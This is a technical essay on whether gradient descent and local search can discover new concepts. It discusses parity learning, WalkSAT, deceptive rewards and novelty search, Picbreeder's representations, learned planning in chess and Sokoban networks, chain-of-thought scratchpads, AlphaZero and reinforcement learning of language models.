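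An extremely flat saddle point slows training. For the parity of n bits, there is a half-learned solution around which the loss can fall only as roughly the (n/2)th power of the distance moved. With 100 bits, moving a distance of 0.1 would lower the loss by something like 10⁻⁵⁰, leaving out constant factors. Furman and colleagues had a computer check their two main proofs, but these concern tree tensor networks, not the networks that engineers normally use. If ordinary networks behave similarly, a path to the answer exists but its slope is too small for gradient descent to follow, which is different from being trapped in a valley, as a sceptic might imagine.

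### Local search that works

Other constraints give much more useful feedback than exclusive-ors. In a satisfiability problem, each variable is true or false, and every condition on a list has to hold. A typical condition, or clause, is "a or not b or c". It fails for only one of the eight combinations of a, b and c, so random values satisfy seven-eighths of such clauses. If an exclusive-or equation holds, changing any one of its variables breaks it, whereas an "or" clause often still holds because another part of it is true.

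In 1994 Selman, Kautz and Cohen published WalkSAT, a local search for these problems. It starts with random values and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a clause that currently fails.
2. If changing one of its variables would break no other clause, change that variable.
3. Otherwise, change either a random variable in the clause or the one that breaks the fewest other clauses. A fixed probability decides between the two.

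WalkSAT can leave a local minimum because it can accept a change that breaks more clauses than it repairs, though every change repairs at least one.

Systematic search instead fixes the variables one after another, follows the consequences and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction, so it is deliberate search in the sense used here. On hard random problems with three variables in each clause, the best systematic programs of the early 1990s could handle about 400 variables. Selman and his colleagues used local search to solve problems with up to 2,000. Such random problems usually have solutions if they have fewer than about 4.27 clauses per variable. In 2005 Seitz, Alava and Orponen found that, with good settings, WalkSAT's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the problem, even above 4.2 clauses per variable.

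So a problem with thousands of constraints that must all hold at once can still suit local search better than deliberate search. But systematic programs usually do better on problems with a lot of regular structure, such as checking the design of a computer chip. They can also prove that no solution exists, which WalkSAT can't.

### Solutions in separate clusters

Local search works poorly when a problem has so many clauses that its solutions form widely separated clusters. The mathematician David Gamarnik and his colleagues call this separation the overlap gap property, and have used it to prove that whole families of algorithms fail. For example, two solutions might agree on more than 90% of the variables or on fewer than 60%, but never on a percentage in between.

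The argument applies to stable algorithms, whose answer changes only slightly when the problem changes slightly. If we replace the clauses of a random problem one at a time until none of the originals are left, the first and last problems are unrelated, so the algorithm's answers to them should agree on only about half the variables. Each replacement changes the answer only a little, so at some point the answer has to agree with the first one on about 75% of the variables. If the gap also applies between solutions of different problems along the way, no two of them agree on about 75% of the variables, so the algorithm must have failed on at least one of the problems.

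Many local methods are stable in this sense, including some noisy forms of gradient descent if they don't run for too long. In 2021, Bresler and Huang used a more elaborate gap to show that a large family of stable algorithms fails on random satisfiability problems with long clauses, at densities where solutions still exist. Coja-Oghlan, Haqshenas and Hetterich had already proved by another method that WalkSAT fails on such problems (*Walksat Stalls Well Below Satisfiability*, 2017). But nobody has a deliberate method that solves them efficiently either.

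Systems of exclusive-or equations are the exception. Large random systems can also have their solutions in separate clusters, and local search gets stuck on them, as the physicist Federico Ricci-Tersenghi described in *Being Glassy Without Being Hard to Solve* (2010). Elimination still solves them quickly, and the proof about stable algorithms doesn't apply because elimination isn't stable. In the system of four equations above, replacing the 0 in the last equation with a 1 changes every bit of the solution, from 1010 to 0101.

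## What if the payoff comes only after many steps?

Sceptics also say that gradient descent lacks the foresight that lets a person work for years on an idea that has produced nothing yet.

How much a delayed reward matters depends on why the early steps bring none. There may be no signal until the last step. The signal may be misleading, so that the early steps seem to make things worse. Or an idea may prove useful long afterwards, in a field its inventor never thought about.

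### A lock with 20 switches

Suppose a lock has 20 switches, each up or down, and opens for only one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Someone who tries combinations at random needs about a million attempts on average, or half as many if they keep a list to avoid repeats. If a click signals each correct switch, 40 attempts are enough, because no switch takes more than two.

A system could learn to open the lock by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely. The standard way to do this with gradients is the policy gradient. The system makes N attempts, a₁ to a_N, and attempt aᵢ earns the reward Rᵢ. If p(a) is the probability that the system makes attempt a with its current parameters, the estimated direction of improvement is

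g = (1/N) Σ Rᵢ ∇ log p(aᵢ)

Each term in g is the direction that would make one attempt more likely, multiplied by the reward for that attempt. The training program then moves the parameters a little in the direction g. If the lock stays shut every time, every reward is zero, so g is zero and the parameters don't change. Many programs first subtract the average reward from each reward to reduce noise, but here the average is also zero, so g is still zero.

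The true slope is very small but not zero. Suppose each switch has its own parameter, the log-odds of choosing the correct position, and the system starts by choosing at random. The slope of the average reward with respect to each parameter is then about 5 × 10⁻⁷. If the system earned a point for every correct switch instead, the slope would be 0.25, about 500,000 times as large. With a reward only for opening the lock, a batch of 1,000 attempts has about one chance in 1,000 of containing a success, so the estimated slope is almost always exactly zero.

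If training on one success raises the probability of each correct choice from 50% to 60%, the chance of opening a lock with 20 switches rises 38-fold, to about one in 27,000. But the average number of attempts needed for the first success doubles with every extra switch, reaching about a trillion with 40 switches.

Foresight doesn't help with this lock either. A failed attempt rules out one combination and gives no hint about the others, so a brilliant engineer would need as many attempts as a simple program. With a hidden parity, by contrast, the examples contain the answer and elimination can extract it. People open real locks faster because they get information in other ways, such as listening for clicks, taking the lock apart or asking someone who knows the combination. A learning system can similarly benefit from partial credit, demonstrations or earlier training that makes good attempts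 more likely. (Whether reinforcement learning then extends what a language model can do is a separate question.)

### When the signal points the wrong way

Suppose the system earns one point for every switch in the wrong position and 100 points for opening the lock. If it starts by choosing at random, the slope for each parameter is about −0.25, so training moves all 20 switches toward the wrong position. More attempts per batch only make the estimate of this direction more accurate.

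Researchers call such a reward deceptive. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get out, you first have to push them together, which seems to make things worse.

Lehman and Stanley tested deception with a simulated robot in a maze. Six sensors measured the distance to the nearest obstacles and four showed the rough direction of the goal. A small neural network turned these readings into movements. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT started with very small networks, changed their weights, and occasionally added units and connections.

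In some runs, the algorithm favoured robots that finished closer to the goal in a straight line. The harder maze had dead ends near the goal, and the only way there first led through places that scored much worse. In other runs, the algorithm ignored the goal and favoured robots that finished somewhere new. This method is called novelty search. The novelty of a robot x was

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

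where μ₁ to μₖ are the k robots that finished nearest to it, and dist is the squared distance between two finishing points. The comparison included an archive of earlier robots that had been new in their time, which discouraged the search from returning to the same places. Lehman and Stanley also ran the algorithm with random selection.

| The algorithm favoured | Easier maze solved | Harder maze solved |
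|---|---|---|
| New finishing points | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Robots at random | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

Each run could test up to 250,000 robots, and novelty search needed about 35,000 on average to solve the harder maze. Even in the easier maze, it was about three times as fast as rewarding robots for finishing close to the goal. Once many robots had finished in a dead end, others that finished there scored low, so robots that had gone elsewhere became parents even if they were farther from the goal.

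Novelty search also worked for a simulated two-legged robot, which at first could only fall over. It rewarded the robot for falling in new ways, and once the robot had fallen in several ways, the easiest new thing to do was take a step. Robots rewarded for novelty walked 4.04 metres on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for robots rewarded for distance.

Gradient descent on the same score would face the same dead ends as NEAT, although NEAT is not itself a gradient method. The maze was deceptive only because the score used straight-line distance. Distance along the corridors would have guided the robot correctly, but calculating it requires solving the maze first. People also helped novelty search by choosing to compare robots by where they finished. When novelty was measured only by distance from the goal, the algorithm solved the harder maze in 11 of 40 runs.

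### Stepping stones

Lehman and Stanley argue more generally from these results that the stepping stones to an ambitious goal often don't look like the goal, so a search that rewards resemblance to it discards them. They suggest keeping whatever is new, which will preserve some of the right stepping stones even though nobody can tell in advance which they are. In a dissertation supervised by Stanley, Woolley (2012) likewise argues that a search aimed directly at a solution may fail to find it even when it exists.

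The obvious objection to novelty search is that there are far too many ways to do something new. With the 20 switches, it does little more than list the combinations already tried. Lehman and Stanley tested the objection by removing two of the maze's outer walls, so that a robot could always find new places by wandering farther into the empty space outside. Novelty search then succeeded in only five of 100 runs.

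They reply that most tasks limit behaviour in some way, as walls do in a maze. A robot's body and the laws of physics limit what it can do, and many different networks produce the same behaviour. NEAT also tries small networks first, so simple behaviours come before complicated ones. When the researchers compared 200 points along each robot's route instead of only the last one, novelty search solved the original maze about as quickly as before. Rewarding closeness was not a real alternative in the open maze, since it succeeded in only two of 100 runs.

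The robots in the test with 200 points still moved inside the same walls, so the test shows that a more detailed description of behaviour does little harm, but not that novelty search can work in a much larger world. Mathematics seems more like the open maze, because anyone can produce endless new definitions by changing conditions, and most of them lead to nothing useful. Lehman and Stanley accept that novelty search will fail in some domains, and suggest combining it with an objective or with minimum requirements that every candidate has to meet. Some such requirement is probably necessary for finding concepts, and the history of mathematics gives an idea of what it might be.

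### Imaginary numbers

Imaginary numbers, the square roots of negative numbers, seem to be a clear case of an idea that became useful long after it was conceived. In 1545 the Italian mathematician Girolamo Cardano looked for two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 40. He found 5 + √−15 and 5 − √−15, but he considered the result useless. Nobody at the time could have foreseen that electrical engineers would begin to use imaginary numbers for alternating current in the 1890s, or that Erwin Schrödinger would put one into the basic equation of quantum mechanics in 1926.

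Mathematicians had a reason to keep the idea much sooner than that. Cardano's book also gave a formula for solving cubic equations. For x³ = 15x + 4, the formula gives

x = ∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121)

This looks meaningless, yet x = 4 is a solution, since 64 = 60 + 4. In 1572 Rafael Bombelli showed how to get 4 from the expression. By the ordinary rules of algebra, the cube of 2 + √−1 is 2 + √−121, and the cube of 2 − √−1 is 2 − √−121. So x is (2 + √−1) + (2 − √−1), and the imaginary parts cancel, leaving 4.

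Bombelli needed some foresight for this, but he didn't have to look centuries ahead. He knew the answer had to be 4, so he knew what kind of cube roots to look for. He also had to accept dubious-looking quantities in the middle of the calculation, but they proved useful by the end of it.

Later mathematicians used imaginary numbers on problems of their own. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler connected them with sines and cosines. Around 1800 Caspar Wessel and Jean-Robert Argand drew them as points in a plane, where multiplying by √−1 means a quarter turn. The uses in physics were unforeseen, but they weren't pure coincidence. Alternating currents and quantum states both oscillate, so a number system that handles rotation suits them well.

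People reached the distant payoff through a series of nearer ones, each from a different problem. Between those payoffs, books preserved the idea, much as the archive in novelty search keeps a record of earlier robots. Training with one fixed loss has no equivalent, because the loss does not reward keeping an idea that will help only with a problem nobody has set yet. Varied training problems reduce this difference, since an idea that is useless for one problem may help with another.

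### Two ways to draw a skull

How a result is reached may also affect how useful it is afterwards. The main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. The site showed 15 pictures at a time, the user picked one or more, and a version of NEAT produced mutated offspring. Users could continue from any published picture, and the site set no overall goal. People started from abstract shapes and ended up with pictures of butterflies, cars and skulls.

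A small neural network generated each picture. The network took a point's coordinates and its distance from the centre as input, and output the point's colour. Researchers can therefore display the activity of any unit inside the network as a picture too.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) took a network that drew a skull and rewrote it as an equivalent network with ordinary layers. They replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. Training took 100,000 steps, each using every pixel of a 256 × 256 image, and the resulting image looked the same as the original.

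The two networks were very different inside. In the bred network, the units' pictures became symmetrical early on, and separate units corresponded to the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, most units showed irregular patches, and the two halves matched only in the final image. Changing one weight in the bred network could widen the mouth or make the skull wink, whereas changing one in the trained network produced meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a "fractured entangled representation", fractured because the network handles one regularity, here the symmetry, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other.

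They found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple, and training still produced disorganised representations in networks with the more usual ReLU units. To check whether order was hidden in combinations of weights, they also changed many weights at once in random directions. Again, only the bred skull varied in meaningful ways.

Kumar and colleagues think the order of discovery explains much of the difference. The bred skull's ancestors became symmetrical between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before they looked like a skull, and later changes built on that symmetry. Gradient descent optimized for the skull image from the start and could reproduce it without treating its two halves as one pattern.

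They also tried gradient descent on the bred network's original wiring, which has far fewer connections. All three attempts failed to draw the skull, even though weights that draw it were known to exist. The extra connections in the layered version made the picture learnable but did not lead to the orderly solution.

These results matter for the second sense of discovery, forming an internal representation. The trained network drew a symmetrical picture without any apparent concept of symmetry, but the task didn't require one. The training data included every pixel of the only picture the network would ever draw, so it never had to predict one half from the other. The two networks also differed in several other ways. People, who like symmetry, chose the bred network's ancestors, and NEAT let that network grow from a simple beginning.

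Kumar and colleagues see gradient descent as only part of the problem. Woolley and Stanley had earlier set Picbreeder images as targets for NEAT itself, and the resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals. This suggests that aiming at a fixed target also contributes, whatever the search method.

The evidence that large language models have the same flaw is weaker. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got it right. Kumar and colleagues say that the later model may have unified its arithmetic or may have seen more examples, so correct answers alone can't refute their hypothesis. Wrong answers can also have other causes. GPT-4o replaced every second number in a list correctly but made mistakes when replacing the words of a sentence. Replacing words can make a sentence ungrammatical, which makes the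 second task harder for a reason unrelated to fracture.

### Does the path matter?

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (2026), the mathematician Jeremy Budd and the interviewer Tim Scarfe build a broader theory on the skull experiment. They argue that creative reasoning depends on understanding and respecting the path by which knowledge arose. This goes beyond the case for novelty search. They think creativity is structured, like fitting together pieces of a puzzle that never existed, and that novelty without such constraints produces "slop". In their view, current networks combine familiar patterns well but fail when a problem is really new.

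YouTube began as a video dating site, which is one of their examples of a strange stepping stone. The example shows that a useful path can look irrelevant at first, but not that taking such paths is a good strategy. To judge the strategy, we would also have to count the strange beginnings that led nowhere and, in mathematics, the ideas that were abandoned.

If the path is essential, gradient descent with a fixed target should not be able to produce an orderly network. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that it sometimes can. They confirmed that ordinary training usually gives fractured solutions. But when they kept the special wiring of a Picbreeder network in its layered form and retrained the other weights, some units became symmetrical. They got clearer structure by repeatedly removing units that duplicated others and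 continuing to train, which in one case cut a network from 5,477 weights to 343. Three standard ways of removing the same number of weights did not make the structure clearer.

Each picture also had a best number of layers, and the structure weakened if the network was deeper or shallower. Do and colleagues measured structure by changing one weight at a time and asking a vision-language model (which can answer questions about images) whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. They acknowledge that this measure is imperfect.

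Other researchers have asked whether orderly representations are useful later. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares bred and trained networks that draw identical pictures. According to its title, the bred networks have the advantage of resisting catastrophic forgetting, which is the loss of earlier skills when a network learns something new. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) rebuilt Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of people, which could help separate the effect of human taste from that of open-ended search. But it aimed to recreate the original site's conditions, not the quality of the networks' representations.

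The strongest evidence against the need for a special path comes partly from two of the theory's supporters, Lehman and Stanley. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak, Lehman and Stanley, 2026) repeated the butterfly comparison and again found a disorganised network after ordinary training. The researchers then added a second network that learned to compress and reconstruct the first network's activity. The first network now had to draw the butterfly while keeping its activity easy to compress, which favours regular patterns. Gradient descent then produced visibly more regular representations.

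The method also helped a small network built like a language model learn division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. In the median run, the network reached 99% accuracy on unseen problems in about a twelfth as many training steps as it took without the second network, although training the second network also takes computation. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that open-ended search may therefore not be necessary. The extra term in the loss rewards regularity immediately, so gradient descent can produce it even if its other benefits come only later. But people had to decide beforehand that regularity was worth rewarding.

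## Can gradient descent train a system that searches?

Even if sceptics are right that local search cannot reach a concept directly, gradient descent may still be able to train a system that can search for it. Natural selection similarly made very few wheels directly, but it produced engineers, who have made billions.

For this reply to work, training has to produce systems that search, and their search has to reach further than the training did.

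### Does training favour search?

In their paper on mesa-optimizers, Hubinger and colleagues argued that if training tends to produce compact solutions, it should tend to produce inner search, because a procedure that searches for a good response can be much shorter than a complete list of good responses to every situation.

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov objected that this argument ignores how much computation a search takes. Programmers like short programs because their time is worth more than the computer's. But one of the shortest sorting programs shuffles a list at random until it is in order. With ten items, that takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average.

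Engineers fix the size of a network before training, so a single pass through it has a fixed number of operations. Vendrov imagines a network with at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications in each step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Any operations the network uses to compare candidates can't be used to work out a good response directly. He therefore expects training to produce networks that rely on bundles of rules of thumb more often than networks that search.

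He allowed for exceptions, such as a maze that changes at random every time. Rules of thumb have few regularities to use there, so search may be worthwhile. His argument also does not cover systems that pursue a goal without comparing candidates, such as a thermostat.

John Wentworth, who also writes about AI alignment, replied that good search uses heuristics and involves much more than listing and checking candidates. One general way to make a heuristic is to drop some of a problem's constraints and use the solution of the easier problem as a guide. For instance, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance to the goal. This distance misled the simulated robots in Lehman and Stanley's maze, but the standard path-finding algorithm A* can use it safely because it stores alternative routes and returns to them when a promising one fails.

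Wentworth also argues that search is recursive. Someone planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle can first look for a route to Sacramento, which is a smaller problem of the same kind. A network that can find a route between any two places can use the same machinery for every part of the trip, which should take fewer parameters than a separate rule for each route. Wentworth expects training to favour solutions that need few parameters, because the other parameters can then vary freely and there are more ways to arrive at such a solution. Vendrov doubts this because he thinks gradient descent tends to find functions that are small in a certain mathematical sense, and these need not have short descriptions.

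They also disagree about what "search" means. Vendrov reserves the word for processes that evaluate many candidates, and would hardly count a person who considers a few dozen. Wentworth uses it for any procedure that accepts a wide range of goals and returns a plan. Wentworth's definition is more useful here, because an engineer can invent a wheel by considering only a few well-chosen ideas. Vendrov's point about the computation search requires applies under either definition, and the only way to find out how much it matters is to look inside trained networks.

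### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network, normally combines its network with a separate tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without that search, so that it chose each move in a single pass. The network is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It keeps a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, and each of its 15 layers passes information between squares.

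The researchers needed positions where rules of thumb fail. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. In one of these, White sacrifices a knight, Black has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate. If the network only recognised that the sacrifice looked promising, the square where the rook will land should not matter much.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues replaced the network's numbers for one square with numbers from a slightly altered position. In a late layer, replacing those for the square where the player's second move would end had the same average effect as lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The most sensitive of the other squares, excluding the square changed in the altered position and the first move's destination, had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%. A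 probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal numbers, could also identify the player's second move in 92% of the puzzles before the player had made the first.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that a chess network contains information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and found signs that it considers several lines of play. How far it looks ahead depends strongly on the position.

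The network also contains rules of thumb, which sometimes override its look-ahead. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that each layer favoured. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move and a later layer replaced it, usually with a quieter one. The network still represented the winning line in these positions, and it solved 71.7% of them when its bias toward safe play was weakened.

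These results count against Vendrov's guess that such a network would not search. But he had good reason to be unsure, because the network is trained to imitate the results of a tree search that people programmed. Leela therefore doesn't show that gradient descent can arrive at look-ahead without such help.

### Planning without a teacher

Sokoban provides a better test. In this puzzle the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a network that learned the game from rewards alone in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The network had no built-in tree search or model of how moves change the board. It trained for 250 million moves.

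The researchers trained probes on the network's activity at each square to predict whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels it started with a short route that turned out to be blocked, then switched to a longer one. Its plans also improved when the researchers made it wait five turns before moving.

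A probe can detect information that the network doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also changed the network's plans. They designed 200 levels with a short and a long route to the boxes. Then they added signals to the network's activity that marked the short route as unused and pointed toward the long one. The network solved the levels by the long route in 90 to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they changed, compared with about 30% for random signals. Redirecting a box worked less often, in 56 to 81% of cases, compared with 4 to 32% for random signals.

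Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. When a planned route runs into an obstacle, the system does a form of backtracking. Negative values spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, which lets another route take over. Gradient descent produced a system that looks ahead and backtracks, although nobody programmed it to do either.

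The result fits one of Vendrov's exceptions, because Sokoban levels vary too much for simple rules to work. People also chose a helpful architecture, with a memory that has the same layout as the board and calculations that repeat several times before each move. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in one other game and one other type of network, but they leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in any environment.

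### How far one pass can reach

The evidence for planning inside language models is more limited. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested five Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is…", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that comes next. Only models with at least 14 billion parameters consistently succeeded. When the models wrote rhyming lines, even the large ones did not work backward from the rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes information about later words that researchers can decode from information that affects what the model writes, since a model can contain decodable information that has no effect on its writing.

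Problems about graphs, which are networks of points joined by links, can be used to measure the limits of a single pass. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* that a simplified transformer with L layers can tell whether two points are connected if the graph's diameter is at most 3ᴸ links. Three layers can therefore handle a diameter of 27 links, and five can handle 243. But training leads to this method only if most of the examples are within the limit. Otherwise the network learns to guess from how many links each point has.

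A network with enough layers to search may still fail to learn how. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) found that training became harder as graphs grew, and that using larger models did not solve the problem. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves a more favourable result, that each extra layer doubles how far ahead a network can look. But its account of how networks learn this relies on a carefully arranged series of examples and a first layer that the researchers fixed in advance.

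### Writing down the steps

A language model can get around the limits of a single pass by writing down intermediate results in what researchers call a scratchpad. The model makes another pass for each new word, and each pass can use everything written so far.

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, proposed the "globality degree" as a measure of how much a task needs a scratchpad. It is the smallest number of pieces of the input that a learner must consider together to get any useful information about the answer, beyond how often each symbol occurs.

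For example, suppose a graph is either one ring of 2n points or two separate rings of n points, and the task is to tell whether two marked points are on the same ring. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task in 100,000 training steps once n reached 7. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that ordinary transformers can efficiently learn to do better than chance only if the degree stays constant as the problem grows. They call this limit the globality barrier, and they proved that learning fails for a variant of the ring task, under technical assumptions.

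Parity is on the wrong side of the barrier because no incomplete set of the relevant bits gives any information about the answer. Writing down partial parities solves this. Here is the parity of eight bits, worked out from left to right:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Parity so far | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

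Each entry in the bottom row after the first depends only on the bit above it and the entry to its left. For example, the third is 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. The last entry is the parity of all eight bits, but no step uses more than two values, so the globality degree falls from eight to two.

Partial results also make secret positions easier to find. If the training data include the running parity after each secret bit, a learner can find the positions one at a time.

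In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) gave the first proof that neural networks benefit from training on intermediate results. When the training data include partial parities, the number of training steps needed to learn parity grows only polynomially with the number of bits. They extended the result to every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, provided the data include enough intermediate results.

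In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) analysed a transformer that combines bits in pairs. For eight secret bits, it computes four parities of two bits, then two parities of four bits, then the answer. If the training program supplies the correct result at every step, the transformer learns the task in a single gradient update. But Kim and Suzuki had built two-bit parity into the network as a fixed function that turns the average of two values into their product, so gradient descent only had to find which positions to combine. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a similar advantage for the parity of a whole string.

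A model can also learn the steps without learning the general rule. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer on the ring task with the path around the ring written out. It soon solved paths of six steps perfectly, the length used in training, but failed on paths of twelve. They then introduced an "inductive scratchpad", which hides everything except the question and the latest step, so that the model has to learn one rule for getting from each step to the next. The model could then handle the longer paths. A model trained on parities of up to 30 bits also worked on strings of 50 to 55 bits, and one trained to add numbers of up to ten digits could add 18-digit numbers.

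### Who supplies the steps?

Someone who writes partial parities into the training data already knows the secret positions. So the proofs show that gradient descent can learn a method once a person has broken it into steps, but not that it can discover the method.

Abbe and colleagues proved that on their variant of the ring task, a transformer with a scratchpad (blank space for its work) still fails if the training loss depends only on the final answer. They therefore distinguish an "agnostic" scratchpad, which the model fills without guidance, from an "educated" one, whose contents a person designed.

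Scoring a network's answer at every intermediate step can also encourage it to learn shortcuts. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a network trained this way to say whether a path joined two points. Each thinking step passes information only between neighbouring points, so for points twelve links apart, a method that followed the path could only have guessed after the first step. The network was already right about 65 to 70% of the time at that stage. The shortcuts it had learned improved its early answers, but it failed on longer paths, even with many more steps.

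Easier problems can take the place of written steps. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, proved that a very simple transformer rewarded only for the correct final answer can learn to follow a chain one link at a time, provided its training examples include enough short chains. If the model starts by choosing at random among three links at each point, it will follow a chain of two links correctly about once in nine attempts, but a chain of twelve only about once in 531,441. Success on short chains teaches it how to take a single link, and the same rule then works on long ones. With too few short chains, the reward signal vanishes and learning becomes infeasible.

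*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) proposes a related method in which a model forms its own intermediate steps without labels for them, though people still have to choose and arrange the training inputs that lead it to do so.

Language models get many of their steps from textbooks, proofs and worked solutions, which contain many of the steps that led to existing concepts. For a concept that nobody has thought of, the useful steps may not be in any text, and it is hard to know which easier problems would lead to it. A system would have to find at least some of those steps by searching.

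### How AlphaZero learns from its own search

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2018) learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, with no examples of human games. It combines a neural network with a tree search, and each improves the other.

Given a position, the network produces a probability for every legal move and a prediction of who will win. The search then explores possible continuations. At each position in the tree, it picks the move with the highest value of

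Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average predicted result of the continuations explored after that move, P is the network's probability for the move, n is how many times the search has tried the move, N is how many times it has visited the position, and c sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. As n grows, that term shrinks and Q counts for more. After a fixed number of visits, the program normally plays the move that the search tried most often, though in training it sometimes picks another for variety.

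The network then learns from the search. Leela uses the same method. Sandmann and colleagues explain that it trains its move probabilities to match the share of visits each move received in the search, and its predictions to match the result of the game.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 70%, move B 10% and the remaining moves 20%. The search finds that A loses a piece three moves later, and of its 800 visits, 200 go to A, 500 to B and 100 to the rest. The network's targets are therefore 25%, 62.5% and 12.5%. With the usual loss for probabilities, the slope for each move's score (the number that the network converts into a probability) is the current probability minus the target. This is 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45 for A and 0.1 − 0.625 = −0.525 for B, so a gradient step lowers A's score and raises B's.

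The advantage of B appears only several moves later, but gradient descent now has a slope toward it, which is one way to handle delayed payoffs. The search looks ahead, and training then adjusts the network's initial assessment of similar positions to reflect what the search found. The next search starts from a better assessment, so it can find things that the last one missed. DeepMind reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the best chess programs of the time, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips.

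People supplied the rules of the game, the tree search and a perfectly reliable verifier, since the rules determine who has won. Self-play also avoids the problem of the lock with 20 switches, because one player often wins even when both are beginners, so there is something to learn from at every level. By contrast, a beginner who fails to prove a hard theorem a thousand times may learn nothing.

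*On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, by the mathematician Asvin G. (2026), describes another limit. AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo changed its network between games, but during a game its search used only the concepts the network already had. He argues that this is enough for Go, but that a single mathematical problem can require a new concept. For example, suppose we remove two diagonally opposite corners from a chessboard and try to cover the other 62 squares with dominoes. We learn almost nothing about the other arrangements from each one that fails. But the missing corners have the same colour, and each domino covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement can work. A search that only places dominoes would never find this argument.

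Asvin G. thinks language models have the same limit, because their concepts stay fixed while they work on a problem. The concepts in their weights do stay fixed, but a model can write a new definition in its chain of thought and use it in later steps, which a program that only chooses moves can't do.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

AlphaZero began with random play, whereas a language model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing before reinforcement learning starts. Engineers then let this base model attempt problems in mathematics or programming, and reward it when a verifier accepts the answer. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives the model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably.

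Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 1%, while a trained model solves A in 90% and B never. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model only 15.5%. With 300 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 95% chance of solving B, so it averages about 98%. The trained model can't average more than 50% because it never solves B.

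Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several model families and training methods, on problems in mathematics, programming and image interpretation. The trained models did better than the base models when given few attempts, but worse when given many. The base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. On this evidence, reinforcement learning had made successful approaches more common without adding new ones. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger model, did add new patterns of reasoning, but these came from the stronger model.

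The policy gradient helps explain the result, because it directly reinforces only approaches that the model tries. Training can also make a rare approach rarer by strengthening a common one.

A high score with many attempts may partly reflect luck. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a thousand random guesses include the right one 63% of the time. But guessing can't explain the results in programming, where a program has to pass tests.

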